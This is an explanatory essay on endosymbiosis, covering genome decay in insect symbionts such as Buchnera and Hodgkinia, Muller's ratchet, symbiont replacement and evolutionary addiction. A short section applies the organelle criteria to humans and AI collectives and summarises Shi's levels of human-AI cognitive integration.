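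*Buchnera* has lived in aphids for over 100 million years, and the two jointly make several amino acids. Its genome is smaller than those of the chromatophore and UCYN-A, mainly because many genes decay in the sheltered life of an inherited endosymbiont. In 2014, Atsushi Nakabachi and colleagues reported that an aphid protein, RlpA4, ends up inside *Buchnera* cells. The aphid's gene for this protein came from a bacterium other than *Buchnera*. A wider search found no other host protein reliably concentrated in *Buchnera*, but it detected only 1,940 of the 34,616 proteins that the aphid's genome could produce, so it may have missed some.

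| | Genome (million base pairs) | Genes moved to the nucleus | Host proteins in or on it | Divides in step with host | Host can live without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mitochondrion | 0.017 | Many | About 1,100 | Host genes control division | No |
| *Paulinella* chromatophore | 1.0 | About 60 | Hundreds | Yes | No |
| UCYN-A | 1.4 | None found | Over 350 | Yes | Yes, if given nitrogen |
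| *Angomonas* endosymbiont | 0.8 | Apparently one | 11 | Yes | In some strains |
| *Buchnera* | 0.64 | None that work | One well supported | No strict timing known | No |

The line between endosymbiont and organelle falls in a different place depending on which column is used. *Buchnera* has a smaller genome than UCYN-A, but there is far less evidence that it imports host proteins. The *Angomonas* endosymbiont divides as closely in step with its host as either of the newer organelles, but it receives perhaps a dozen host proteins. Age does not explain the differences, since all four of the younger partnerships may have begun at around the same time.

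### Is the boundary only a convention?

Miroslav Oborník argues in *In the beginning was the word* (2019) that no natural border separates bacteria from organelles that still have their own DNA, so mitochondria and plastids should be classified as bacteria. John McCutcheon and Patrick Keeling, responding to the aphid discovery in 2014, also asked whether such a border exists. They wrote that if it does, biologists should draw it by "evolutionary and mechanistic distinctions" and not by tradition.

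Gruber objects that Oborník's proposal would hide a real difference. A person's mitochondria die with the person, while the person's gut bacteria can live on and may already have spread to someone else. Calling both bacteria makes this difference easier to overlook.

Oborník is right about the word "organelle". No single criterion sorts these cases to everyone's satisfaction, and a different history of discovery might have produced a different list of organelles. But the facts behind the criteria do not depend on the word. Sørensen and colleagues distinguish endosymbionts that need only their host's nutrients from those that need its proteins. In theory, the first kind could live outside the host if given the right nutrients, but the second would also need a way to get the missing proteins inside. An experiment could show which kind a given bacterium is. Applying each criterion to people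 separately is therefore more informative than asking whether people would count as organelles.

### Applying the criteria to people

Gene transfer has no literal counterpart in people's relations with AI, since no human gene has moved into a machine that now does its work. A looser version of the import test is whether people need some essential capacity that only the collective can make. People already depend on many things made elsewhere, but mostly in the way an endosymbiont depends on nutrients. Someone with type 1 diabetes would die without insulin, a protein made in factories, but can change manufacturers, and most children of people with diabetes make their own insulin. A closer match to import would be a capacity that people could not function without, that no other supplier could provide, and that their children could not develop for themselves.

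An AI system that does something people can still do resembles the early stage of protein import, when the host supplies a protein that does the same job as one the endosymbiont still makes. People would become dependent on the system only if they then lost both the skill and the means of teaching it.

The collective would meet the test of timing if it decided when people had children and they could not have them otherwise. A fertility clinic does not meet it, because the clinic may choose the day of conception but does so at the parents' request, and most people can have children without it. Control over reproduction can arise before dependence is deep. In *Angomonas*, the host controls division in a bacterium that still makes nearly everything else for itself. A collective could likewise control births through housing, medicine or law while its members remained able to look after themselves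 in every other respect.

One species can control another's reproduction without the two merging, as horse breeders do. Gruber points out that many domestic species can return to living in the wild and that people can do without any one of them. Domestic species also split into new species without a matching split among their breeders, as happened with bread wheat.

The loss of a separate lineage is a test that applies to populations, not individual people. Meeting it would require people to leave descendants only within the collective, and the human and AI parts of the collective to reproduce together. At present, humans and AI models reproduce independently. A company can make a million copies of a model without a single human birth, for example. The two populations also change separately, even when their members interact all day.

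### Shared thinking is a separate question

None of these criteria concerns thought. Shi asks when a person and an AI system would form a single thinking individual, and describes five levels of integration:

| Level | What marks it | Shi's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | Removing the AI would leave the user's usual ways of thinking unchanged | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | AI retrieves or organises information, while the person sets goals and judges results | Common |
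| Recurrent functional coupling | Over repeated use, each side's next step regularly depends on the other's | Emerging |
| Partial informational integration | Shared records make later behaviour depend on the joint history, with some mutual correction | Possible in AI agents and workflows |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | Person and AI jointly keep and revise representations of events and use them in many kinds of thinking, subject to human goals and values | Not established |

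Heavy use does not by itself move a person up this scale. Shi counts a navigation system as an external scaffold even for a driver who cannot find the way without it. Similarly, an AI agent can keep years of records about its user without those records becoming part of how the user remembers life. To show the highest level, researchers would need evidence that a person's recollections alter the AI's record and that the AI's retrieval measurably reorganises what the person later remembers or infers. These effects would also have to last across sessions and carry over to other kinds of task. Shi's assessments are judgments, not measurements, and the levels need not occur in order.

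Shi notes that evolution can produce a new individual without producing a new mind. The mitochondrion is an example, since it meets every criterion for an organelle and does no thinking. Shi also notes that thinking can become more integrated without creating a new unit of selection. Deep coupling between a person and an AI would be an example if each generation had to build it again, as each generation of legumes has to acquire new rhizobia.

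The two scales also differ on control. Constitutive integration, as Shi defines it, requires that human goals and evaluation still shape what the combined system remembers and revises. An organelle is in nearly the opposite position, because most of the instructions for building and running it are in the nucleus, where it cannot revise them. Close integration on one scale also does not require close integration on the other. Two parents could share all their memories with an AI and still have a child who grew up without one, while people in a collective that decided when its members had children might use AI only for simple tasks such as looking up train times.

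## How symbiont genomes decay and trap their hosts

The bacterium *Buchnera* supplies aphids with amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. It cannot live outside an aphid, and an aphid without it has few or no young. *Buchnera* became dependent because of the way aphids pass it on, while aphids came to need it partly by adapting to it as it deteriorated.

### Why inherited bacteria lose genes

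An aphid mother passes only a small sample of her *Buchnera* to each of her young, so by chance a slightly defective bacterium may get into an embryo while better ones stay behind. Over many generations, such accidents can spread a harmful mutation through a whole population. This process, called genetic drift, is strongest in small populations. One insect may contain a huge number of symbionts, but the population size that matters for drift depends largely on the number of hosts (Bennett and Moran, *Heritable symbiosis*, 2015), and animals are much scarcer than free-living bacteria.

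Isolation makes the damage hard to repair. Free-living bacteria can take in DNA from other bacteria, which sometimes replaces a broken gene with a working one. *Buchnera* passes only from mother to offspring and almost never encounters foreign DNA it could use. *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* (Michalik, Franco and colleagues, 2026) compared 63 genomes of *Sulcia* and 67 of *Vidania*, two bacteria that have lived in sap-feeding insects called planthoppers for about 263 million years. Both had lost many genes and gained none.

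Many of the lost genes had stopped being useful. A bacterium inside an insect cell does not need genes for surviving in soil or digesting unusual foods. If a mutation breaks one of them, the bacterium reproduces as well as before, so selection does not remove the mutation. The broken gene remains as useless DNA until a deletion removes it. Deletions are more common than insertions in bacteria, so the genome shrinks even if a smaller genome has no advantage. The review *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* calls this one of the most widely accepted explanations, but says that biologists are far from establishing the mechanisms.

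Even the genes a symbiont still needs deteriorate. In the 1990s Nancy Moran compared genes from *Buchnera* and other insect symbionts with those of free-living relatives. The symbionts' genes had changed faster, and in *Buchnera* the extra changes were mostly ones that alter proteins, as expected if selection was failing to remove harmful mutations. Symbiont proteins also tend to work less efficiently and lose their shape more easily in heat. *Buchnera* partly compensates by making large amounts of chaperones, which help other proteins keep their shape. It constantly makes one of them at a level that the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* reaches only under extreme heat.

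### Muller's ratchet

Muller's ratchet, named after the American geneticist Hermann Muller, is the accumulation of harmful mutations in a population that reproduces without sex. If individuals are grouped by how many harmful mutations they carry, new mutations keep moving offspring into worse groups, while selection keeps shrinking those groups.

Suppose that each individual acquires U new harmful mutations per generation on average, and that each mutation reduces reproduction by a fraction s. Mutation and selection balance when the average individual carries U/s harmful mutations. In a population of N individuals, the number in the least-mutated class is then

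n₀ = N·exp(−U/s)

The exponential is the share of individuals with no mutations when mutations are distributed at random with an average of U/s per individual. If U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, the average is five, and about 0.67% of individuals have none. That is about 7 individuals in a population of 1,000 and 6,700 in a population of one million.

Sooner or later, none of the seven mutation-free individuals will leave an unmutated descendant. A sexual population could recreate the lost class, because parents with different defects can have offspring that inherit the undamaged version of each gene. An asexual population would need a mutation that exactly reverses an earlier one, which is rare. The best remaining individuals now carry one harmful mutation, and after a while there are only about seven of them too. When they disappear, the ratchet turns again. The larger population is far less likely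 to lose its class of 6,700 by chance, so its ratchet turns much more slowly.

The ratchet works mainly through mild mutations. If s were 0.1 instead of 0.02, individuals would carry an average of one harmful mutation, and about 368 of the 1,000 would carry none. A mutation that badly damages *Buchnera* therefore tends to disappear, while one that makes a protein slightly less stable can spread. The formula is a simplification, since real mutations differ in their effects and some are beneficial. It also gives the size of the best class but not how quickly that class will vanish.

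Many symbioses have lasted more than 100 million years, even though the ratchet would eventually destroy a symbiont if nothing checked it. One reason is that selection also acts on hosts. An aphid whose bacteria work badly has fewer young, so fewer copies of those bacteria survive. *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria* examined 297 genes in bacteria from lice and found signs of stronger selection against protein changes in the bacteria with smaller genomes. It also suggests that large insect populations soften the ratchet's effects. Gene loss also slows once most remaining genes are indispensable. Michalik and colleagues point out that *Buchnera* strains from distantly related aphids still have much the same genes in much the same order.

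### How small a genome can become

| Bacterium | Where it lives | Genome size (base pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* | Animal guts; also grows alone in the laboratory | About 4.6 million |
| *Buchnera* | Aphids | About 640,000 |
| *Hodgkinia*, where it has not split | Cicadas | About 144,000 |
| *Nasuia* | Leafhoppers | From about 108,000 |
| *Vidania*, smallest strain | A planthopper of the genus *Saccharosydne* | 50,141 |

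The smallest genome researchers have designed for a bacterium that can grow alone, in a rich broth, has 531,000 base pairs. Several insect symbionts have far smaller genomes, so they must get help with basic functions. The smallest *Vidania* genome has only 68 protein-coding genes with known functions. Another, from the planthopper *Malenia bosnica*, is slightly longer at 52,460 base pairs but has only 62 such genes. Both lack genes for a set of enzymes that every cell needs to build proteins. Michalik and colleagues think the insect probably supplies these enzymes, though they have not observed this.

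The two smallest *Vidania* genomes shrank independently, in insect lineages that separated about 263 million years ago, and ended up with almost the same genes. Their common ancestor had a genome about three times as large and could make seven amino acids that its host needed. Each now makes only phenylalanine, which insects use to harden their outer skeleton. The similarity suggests that selection still protects a core set of genes, since random decay alone would probably have left different ones.

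Changes in the hosts' needs may explain why these genomes shrank so much further than others. *Sulcia* was missing from four of the five planthopper lineages in which *Vidania* had lost the most genes. Other bacteria in some of these insects could make the missing amino acids, and some had switched to eating fungi when young. A gene for making an amino acid can decay harmlessly if the host gets enough of that amino acid elsewhere. But Michalik and colleagues could not establish the order of events, so in some lineages the other bacteria may have arrived only after *Vidania* had begun to fail.

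### The host's side of the trap

Bennett and Moran call inherited, obligate symbiosis an "evolutionary rabbit hole", meaning that it is easy to enter and very hard to leave. Insects cannot repair their bacteria's genes, but selection favours insects that can make up for what the bacteria have lost. The genomes of mealybugs and psyllids, both sap-feeding insects, contain genes for building their bacteria's outer envelope. These genes are highly active in bacteriocytes, the specialised cells that house the bacteria. Like protein import, this help lets the bacteria lose more of their own genes. The host must then keep providing it, and the next loss may require another adaptation.

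Helpful bacteria have lost more genes than harmful ones because their hosts benefit from keeping them alive and evolve ways to support them. A host does not evolve ways to support a disease-causing bacterium, so that bacterium has to keep the genes it needs to survive.

Selection among the bacteria inside a single host adds to the problem. A mutant *Buchnera* that copies itself faster but makes fewer nutrients may become more common among a mother's offspring, even if she has fewer offspring as a result. Aphids with many of these mutants do worse than other aphids, which limits the mutants' spread. Bennett and Moran expect hosts to evolve defences, though when they wrote there was no direct evidence that insects punished uncooperative bacteria. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026) developed a mathematical theory of such conflicts in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*. They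 conclude that the balance usually favours exploitation by the symbiont, especially when each host cell contains many symbionts, and that the result is often a stalemate.

Hosts can also lose abilities. Aphids lack several immune genes that other insects use against bacteria. The loss may have made it easier for *Buchnera* to settle in them, but aphids are vulnerable to bacterial infections. Their development has also come to depend on *Buchnera*, so an aphid without it has few or no young even when its food contains enough nutrients.

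A rich diet can trap a host further. Some aphids live in galls, swellings on plants that probably provide richer sap than usual, and their *Buchnera* have lost the ability to make certain nutrients. The loss does no harm as long as the sap supplies those nutrients. But if the aphids' descendants returned to a plant with poorer sap, *Buchnera* could no longer supply what was missing. The aphids would need to stay on suitable plants or acquire another symbiont.

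### One missing letter of DNA

A change in *Buchnera* can determine where an aphid is able to live. In *Aphid Thermal Tolerance Is Governed by a Point Mutation in Bacterial Symbionts*, Dunbar, Wilson and colleagues (2007) traced a large difference in heat tolerance between laboratory lines of pea aphids to one adenine missing from a run of eleven in *Buchnera*'s DNA. The deletion is in the promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls the activity of a gene called *ibpA*. This gene makes a protein that probably stops other proteins from clumping together in the heat. With the adenine missing, *Buchnera* hardly increases its production of the protein when the temperature rises.

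Dunbar and colleagues warmed two-day-old aphids to 35°C for four hours, about what an aphid might experience after falling onto hot ground. By adulthood, those whose *Buchnera* had the deletion had less than 0.1% as many bacteria as unheated aphids, and most of them never reproduced. Heated aphids with the normal version retained about 30% of their *Buchnera*, and almost all of them reproduced. The aphid lines descended from a single female six years earlier, so differences in the insects' own genes probably don't explain the result.

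The deletion is also helpful in cooler conditions. At a constant 15°C or 20°C, aphids whose bacteria carried it produced young at a higher rate. It had twice taken over laboratory colonies kept at 20°C. It also occurred in 13% of samples from wild aphids. All the samples with the deletion came from Wisconsin and New York, and none came from Arizona or Utah. A later study, *Dynamics of a recurrent Buchnera mutation that affects thermal tolerance*, found that the deletion took over in cool cultures far more often than the estimated mutation rate would predict. Both results suggest that selection favours it in cool places, so it is a poor example of Muller's ratchet. It still shows how much an insect can depend on its bacteria, since an aphid with good genes of its own may become almost sterile after one hot afternoon.

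### *Hodgkinia* in pieces

Cicadas usually carry two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*, and need nutrients from both. In some species, all the *Hodgkinia* in an insect have the same complete genome. But in 2014 Van Leuven and colleagues reported that in some Chilean cicadas of the genus *Tettigades*, *Hodgkinia* had split into two kinds of cell that depend on each other.

Such a split can become permanent without benefiting the cicada or its symbionts. Suppose a cicada carries two lineages of *Hodgkinia*, both with working copies of genes A and B. If one lineage loses A and the other loses B, the cicada still gets the products of both genes, so selection may not remove either loss. But the cicada then needs both lineages and must pass both to its young. If one of them splits again, the cicada may come to need three.

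Researchers suspected that a long life might encourage splitting, so they examined *Magicicada tredecim*, one of the longest-lived cicadas, which takes 13 years to develop. *Genome expansion via lineage splitting and genome reduction* reports that the *Hodgkinia* genome in this cicada had broken into many pieces. According to National Geographic, the researchers identified 17 circles of DNA, none with the full set of genes, and found at least four of them in separate kinds of cell. One guess put the true number of circles between 20 and 50. Lukasik (2018) sampled *Tettigades* cicadas across Chile over three field seasons, and reports in *Multiple origins of interdependent endosymbiotic complexes in a genus of cicadas* that *Hodgkinia* had split more than once within that genus.

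Splitting leaves each lineage with fewer working genes but can greatly increase the total amount of DNA. In extreme cases, a cicada carries at least a dozen *Hodgkinia* lineages whose genomes total more than 1.5 million base pairs, over ten times the length of the original genome. Some lineages are more than a hundred times rarer than others, so a small sample of bacteria could easily miss one that the young cicada needs. Cicadas with many lineages put far more *Hodgkinia* cells into each egg, and the eggs examined so far seem to contain every lineage. The insects therefore use more resources to get roughly the same nutrients as before.

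Campbell, Łukasik and colleagues (2017) contrast *Hodgkinia* with *Sulcia*, whose genome has remained stable. Because the two bacteria live in the same cicadas and pass through the same eggs, the host's long life cannot be the whole explanation for *Hodgkinia*'s decay. *Hodgkinia* may mutate faster. Michalik and colleagues suggest that periodical cicadas such as *M. tredecim* might be in a decline that could end in extinction, although these insects still emerge in enormous numbers.

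### What the trap requires

The decay Bennett and Moran describe occurs when a symbiont reproduces without exchanging genes and passes only from mother to young. Earthworms inherit a bacterium called *Verminephrobacter* from both parents, which can bring different strains together. The bacterium still takes in foreign DNA, and its genome has not shrunk even though the partnership is ancient. Hosts that collect their symbionts from their surroundings, as *Riftia* tubeworms do, also avoid the trap, because those bacteria must still be able to live alone.

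A symbiont's genome can decay even if the symbiont lives outside the host's cells. Some stinkbugs carry a bacterium this way, and its genome has decayed because mothers pass the bacterium to their young. But the host must benefit from the symbiont, since otherwise selection would not favour hosts that support it. The review *Extended genomes* suggests that a symbiont may take several million years to become badly degraded.

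Mitochondria also pass mainly from mother to offspring, yet animals have not had to replace them. Bennett and Moran give two reasons. Selection in the cells that produce eggs removes many harmful mitochondrial mutations before they reach the next generation. The nucleus also controls the copying of mitochondria, so they have little chance to multiply selfishly. Insect symbionts are more precarious because many of their remaining genes are for their own reproduction.

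### Replacing a failing partner

A host that cannot live without a symbiont can sometimes replace the one it has. *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas* (Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 24 species of Japanese cicadas. All had *Sulcia*, but only nine still had *Hodgkinia*. The other 15 carried yeast-like fungi, whose closest relatives are parasites that kill cicadas. The fungi had replaced *Hodgkinia* several times, and in some lineages one fungus had later replaced another. The genome of one of these fungi contained genes for making nearly all the amino acids and vitamins a cicada needs, more than enough to make up for the loss of *Hodgkinia*.

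The old and new symbionts probably have to overlap for a time, because a cicada that lost *Hodgkinia* before gaining a replacement would starve. Research behind the *Dataset for co-phylogenetic analysis of Cicadas and their symbionts* found *Hodgkinia* living inside *Sulcia* cells in insects where a fungus was replacing *Hodgkinia*. In other sap-feeding insects, new symbionts have usually settled in different cells from the older symbiont, which suggests the two lived side by side at first.

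In 2015 Nancy Moran and Yueli Yun replaced the *Buchnera* in pea aphids with *Buchnera* from another strain of pea aphid. UT Austin's *Always and Forever* describes how they eliminated the original bacteria and introduced the new ones during the brief stage when *Buchnera* is outside the mother's cells on its way to the embryos. At least one strain of *Buchnera* made its new hosts more tolerant of heat, which confirmed that the bacteria affect heat tolerance. The experiment also confirmed that aphids can live with a strain they did not inherit, though they remained as dependent on *Buchnera* as before.

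A more radical experiment, reported in *Changing partners in an obligate symbiosis*, replaced *Buchnera* in pea aphids with a bacterium that is normally optional. The new bacterium moved into the cells where *Buchnera* usually lives, and the aphids could survive and reproduce. In aphids that still had *Buchnera*, the same bacterium suppressed it and reduced the aphids' growth and reproduction, so a possible replacement may be harmful while the original still works.

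A new symbiont can live alongside the old one instead of displacing it. The aphid *Cinara cedri* carries both an older symbiont, *Buchnera*, and a newer one, *Serratia symbiotica*. Its *Buchnera* has lost several genes for making amino acids, but *Serratia* still has them, so the aphid now needs both. *Serratia*'s genome has also begun to shrink. A newcomer can make up for the older symbiont's losses for millions of years, but its own genome eventually decays in the same way if it too passes only from mother to young.

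It is hard to say how often replacement happens. Michalik and colleagues found *Vidania* in only 87 of 149 planthopper species, and every species that lacked both *Vidania* and *Sulcia* had a fungus. Counting species exaggerates the number of replacements, because one replacement in an ancestor can account for all its living descendants. Bennett and Moran considered replacement rare compared with the formation of new host species. Some symbionts are also harder to lose than others. The review *Unity Makes Strength* notes that insects have rarely lost *Buchnera* or *Sulcia* but have lost *Sulcia*'s original partner many times.

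Very few hosts seem to have lost their symbionts without replacing them. The best candidates are certain leafhoppers of the subfamily Typhlocybinae, which switched from drinking sap to eating the contents of plant cells and may then have stopped needing their old symbionts. A bacterium with a few hundred genes cannot go back to living on its own, so its line dies out when the host lineage replaces it or stops needing it.

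## Dependence that brings no net benefit

An aphid without *Buchnera* has few or no young. The experiment shows that today's aphids cannot do without *Buchnera*, but not that it does them a great deal of good. A host can come to need a symbiont that never improved its condition, because the host's biology has changed to suit the symbiont. Biologists call this evolutionary addiction. In an interview with Inverse, Tobin Hammer, who studies insects and their microbes, compared it to a caffeine habit. Hammer functions badly without caffeine, but most people would not take that as proof that caffeine is good for the body.

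### Two tests of benefit

A host can suffer if it loses its symbiont today, even if it is no better off than its ancestors were before they had one, as an invented example shows.

| Stage | Host fitness |
|---|---|
| Before infection | 1.00 |
| Soon after infection | 0.95 |
| After the host has adapted to the symbiont | 1.00 |
| After the host has adapted and then lost the symbiont | 0 |

A removal experiment compares the last two rows and gives a benefit of 1.00, because the host now depends on the symbiont for all its fitness. A historical comparison of the third row with the first gives no benefit. Both calculations are correct, but only the historical one shows whether the partnership improved the host's fitness. The loss on removal is a poor guide to that improvement. If the adapted host had reached 1.20 instead, the removal experiment would have given a benefit of 1.20 and the historical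 comparison a benefit of 0.20.

Most of the evidence on symbiosis comes from removing the symbiont, including the fitness losses that Fisher and colleagues collected for hosts deprived of their bacteria. These losses don't show how much the hosts' ancestors gained by taking the bacteria in.

The ecologists Claire de Mazancourt, Michel Loreau and Ulf Dieckmann drew this distinction for mutualisms in general in 2005. They also saw that the ancestor is not quite the right baseline, because a population without the partner would have kept evolving too. A fair test compares hosts adapted to the partner with hosts that have had time to adapt to living alone.

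### A wasp that cannot make eggs

*Asobara tabida* is a small wasp that lays its eggs in fruit fly larvae. It carries *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects and passes from mother to offspring in the egg. Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2001), in *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp*, tested wasps from 13 populations and found *Wolbachia* in every one. Killing the bacteria with antibiotics left the females unable to produce mature eggs. It did not affect the other traits they measured, including body size, activity and male fertility.

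To check whether the antibiotics had caused the sterility directly, Dedeine and colleagues gave them to a close relative, *Asobara citri*, which has no *Wolbachia*. Its females still produced eggs. The researchers also found that egg production in *A. tabida* was related to the density of *Wolbachia* in the female.

Pannebakker, Loppin and colleagues (2007), in *Parasitic inhibition of cell death facilitates symbiosis*, traced the problem to apoptosis, the process by which cells destroy themselves. Insects need some apoptosis to make eggs, but in cured wasps it runs out of control in the egg chambers. The review *Wolbachia and the insect immune system* describes the history that Pannebakker and colleagues propose:

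1. The wasp's cells respond to infection with apoptosis.
2. *Wolbachia* suppresses the apoptosis, which leaves too little for normal egg development.
3. The wasp evolves a stronger signal for apoptosis, and egg development recovers.
4. If the wasp then loses *Wolbachia*, nothing holds the stronger signal back, and the egg chambers die.

Dependence on *Wolbachia* varies within the wasp species *Asobara tabida*. According to *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis*, females from a French strain make no eggs when cured of the bacterium, while cured females from a Canadian strain make a few that abort. The wasp carries three strains of *Wolbachia* but needs only one to make eggs. In a related wasp, *Asobara japonica*, cured females still produce eggs, although their *Wolbachia* is closely related to the strain that *A. tabida* needs. These differences suggest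 that the dependence comes at least partly from the wasp.

Nobody has an uninfected ancestor of *A. tabida* to test, so the historical comparison must be indirect. Since *A. citri* makes eggs without *Wolbachia*, the ancestor of *A. tabida* probably did too. If so, *Wolbachia* now supports an ability the wasps had before it arrived.

### How compensation creates a need

Duur Aanen and Rolf Hoekstra argued in 2007 that *Asobara* shows a general route to obligate symbiosis. A host that cannot get rid of a parasite does best to adjust to it, and the adjustments may work only while the parasite is there. Selection favours each adjustment because it repairs some damage, and dependence is a by-product.

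*Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis* (Sullivan, 2017) describes the same process at the molecular level. A symbiont slightly disturbs an important group of host proteins. Mutations in the host then restore the group to full function with the symbiont present, but the proteins no longer work properly without it.

Sullivan thinks this has happened often, and proposes a way to recognise it. If a host needs its symbiont for a process far older than the symbiosis, the symbiont has probably created the need. The leafhopper *Euscelis plebejus* passes a ball of bacteria to each egg. When experimenters removed the bacteria, the embryos developed without abdominal segments, and when they removed only some of the bacteria, fewer segments were missing. Insects had segmented bodies long before leafhoppers acquired these bacteria. Sullivan infers that leafhopper embryos adjusted to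 having a large foreign object in the egg while segments form, and now develop abnormally without it.

The inference is reasonable for the segments but does not cover the whole partnership, since many leafhoppers also rely on bacteria for nutrients. The same symbiont could provide a real gain in nutrition and also create a purely addictive need in development, so the historical comparison may have to be made separately for each trait.

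A host can also keep adapting to its symbiont and never come out ahead. In the model by Lynch and colleagues, the host's fitness is

W = exp(αs + δh)

Here s is positive if the symbiont supplies the host and negative if it takes from the host, while h measures how well the host extracts resources from the symbiont. The constants α and δ set how much each trait matters to the host. W is 1 when both traits are zero. If the symbiont evolves to take more, so that αs = −0.05, W falls to about 0.95. If the host then evolves to take more in return, so that δh = 0.05, W returns to 1. Lynch and colleagues expect this stalemate in many obligate partnerships. They assume that neither partner can live alone, so their model explains why dependent hosts may fail to benefit but not how they became dependent.

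### Amoebae that came to need their disease

In 1966, bacteria infected a strain of free-living amoebae that the biologist Kwang Jeon was studying, and most of the amoebae died. The survivors kept the bacteria and gradually recovered. By then the amoebae could not live without the bacteria, and antibiotics that killed the bacteria killed the amoebae too. When Jeon introduced the bacteria into uninfected amoebae, these also fell ill, recovered and became dependent.

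The amoeba depends on the bacteria partly because of a gene for an enzyme called S-adenosylmethionine synthetase. Sullivan recounts that the bacteria suppress the amoeba's own version of this gene, so the amoeba has to get from them what it would otherwise make itself. Sullivan thinks the bacteria probably never raised the amoebae's fitness. Jeon and T. I. Ahn reported in 1978 that the bacteria harmed amoebae by making them more sensitive to temperature.

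These experiments are closer to a true historical comparison than any work on wild insects, because uninfected amoebae of the original kind were still available. They do not show whether the amoebae adapted to the bacteria or the bacteria forced the dependence on them. Castelli, Nardi and colleagues (2024), in *Addictive manipulation*, favour the second explanation. They note that dependence reappeared each time the bacteria entered new amoebae, which suggests that the bacteria carry its cause. They also cite experiments that put the nucleus of an infected amoeba into the cell body of an uninfected one. Most of these hybrids died, but a minority survived, which would be surprising if infected amoebae absolutely needed something the bacteria supply.

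The repetition is the stronger of the two arguments, because the outcome should have varied more if each line of amoebae had to wait for its own rare mutations. It is less certain how the bacteria would make the amoebae dependent. Castelli and colleagues mainly suspect a bacterial protein that enters the nucleus and changes the activity of the amoeba's genes, but the link to dependence is tentative. On either account, nothing suggests that the amoebae are better off than they were before 1966.

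### Symbionts that punish their own loss

Plasmids are small pieces of DNA that many bacteria carry in addition to their main chromosome, and some of them kill any cell that loses them. Midha, Rigden and colleagues (2021) explain the mechanism in *Bodo saltans (Kinetoplastida) is dependent on a novel Paracaedibacter-like endosymbiont*. The plasmid has a gene for a long-lasting toxin and another for an antitoxin that breaks down quickly. A cell with the plasmid keeps making both and stays healthy. If a daughter cell fails to inherit the plasmid, it still contains some of each substance but cannot make more. The antitoxin runs out first, and the toxin kills the cell.

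Under the removal test, such a plasmid counts as essential to its host even if it carries nothing useful. The historical comparison shows no benefit, since bacteria that never had the plasmid do not need it. Unlike the wasp's dependence, the host's dependence required no adaptation, because the plasmid itself creates the need.

Some endosymbionts achieve much the same result through their hosts' neighbours. *Paramecium*, the pond organism that can carry algae, may instead carry bacteria of the genus *Caedibacter*. A few of these bacteria escape into the water with coiled ribbons of protein inside them. When a *Paramecium* without the symbiont swallows one, the ribbon unrolls and releases a toxin that kills the *Paramecium*. Cells that carry the bacteria seem to have an antidote. The result of a removal test therefore depends on which other cells are present. A cell that lost its bacteria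 would be in danger among sister cells that still carried them, but should come to no harm alone in a clean dish.

Midha and colleagues suspect that the endosymbiont of *Bodo saltans*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria, works like an addictive plasmid. When they treated *Bodo* with the antibiotic rifampicin, there were fewer cells after 24 hours than in untreated cultures in all three repeats. The bacteria it was eating were resistant to the drug, so starvation was not the cause. Rifampicin had no significant effect on two related species without endosymbionts, or on a third whose endosymbiont supplies nutrients.

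The endosymbiont's genome is consistent with this suspicion. It lacks most of the genes for making amino acids and vitamins that *Bodo* could use, but has three active clusters of genes that resemble known toxin and antitoxin genes. However, Midha and colleagues did not show that these toxins kill *Bodo*. They also could not rule out a nutritional benefit, because the host and symbiont might be able to make the amino acids lysine and threonine together.

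### Constructive neutral evolution

Dependence can also build up when the symbiont has done no damage and no toxin is involved. Suppose a host makes an essential protein and its symbiont happens to release one that does the same job. A mutation that breaks the host's gene would once have been fatal, but now it has no effect. The mutation may disappear or spread through the whole population by chance. If it spreads, the host needs the symbiont. Host fitness stays at 1.00 throughout, and selection never favours dependence.

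This can be slow, but it does not require a small population. If such mutations arise at a rate of u per host per generation, a population of N asexual hosts produces Nu of them each generation. Each has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over, so on average one takes over every 1/u generations, regardless of population size. If u is one in a million, that is a million generations. As in Muller's ratchet, the reverse change is far less likely, so dependence tends to accumulate.

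The biologist Arlin Stoltzfus set out this idea, called constructive neutral evolution, in 1999. Michael Gray and colleagues used it in 2010 to explain why some of the machinery in eukaryotic cells is so elaborate, such as the spliceosome, which cuts unneeded stretches out of RNA and contains more than a hundred proteins. Tyler Brunet and W. Ford Doolittle argued in 2018 that the process is not limited to molecules, and applied it to microbial communities and the origin of the eukaryotic cell. They stressed that once a dependence exists, selection preserves it by removing hosts that lose the partner. Showing that selection maintains a partnership today therefore doesn't provide evidence that selection created it.

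Researchers have tested the idea directly on one molecular machine. Fungal cells have a pump that includes a ring made of three kinds of protein, while most other eukaryotes use only two. The extra protein arose when a gene duplicated. In 2012 Gregory Finnigan and colleagues reconstructed the protein from before the duplication and put it into yeast that lacked both of its descendants. It could do the work of both. Each descendant had lost the ability to fit into certain positions in the ring, so yeast now needs both. Nobody has done a similar experiment for an ancient endosymbiosis, where it is much harder to show that the early steps were neutral.

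### Exploitation instead of mutual aid

Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon argued in 2017 that biologists are too quick to regard endosymbiosis as mutual aid. Evidence of benefit usually concerns the host, and few researchers measure whether the symbiont would do better outside the host. A partnership may last for millions of years because the symbiont cannot leave, or because the host has captured and uses it. In their view, endosymbiosis is more like a power struggle whose balance shifts with circumstances. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* cites their paper to support the claim that even the drawbacks and benefits of mitochondria depend on one's point of reference.

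Keeling's research group has since studied *Euplotes*, a single-celled organism that cannot survive without a bacterium such as *Polynucleobacter*. UBC's *Hostage situation or harmony* quotes the lead author, Vittorio Boscaro, as saying that the bacterium "doesn't gain any advantage in this relationship". *Euplotes* takes in bacteria from its surroundings, uses them, and later replaces them with fresh ones.

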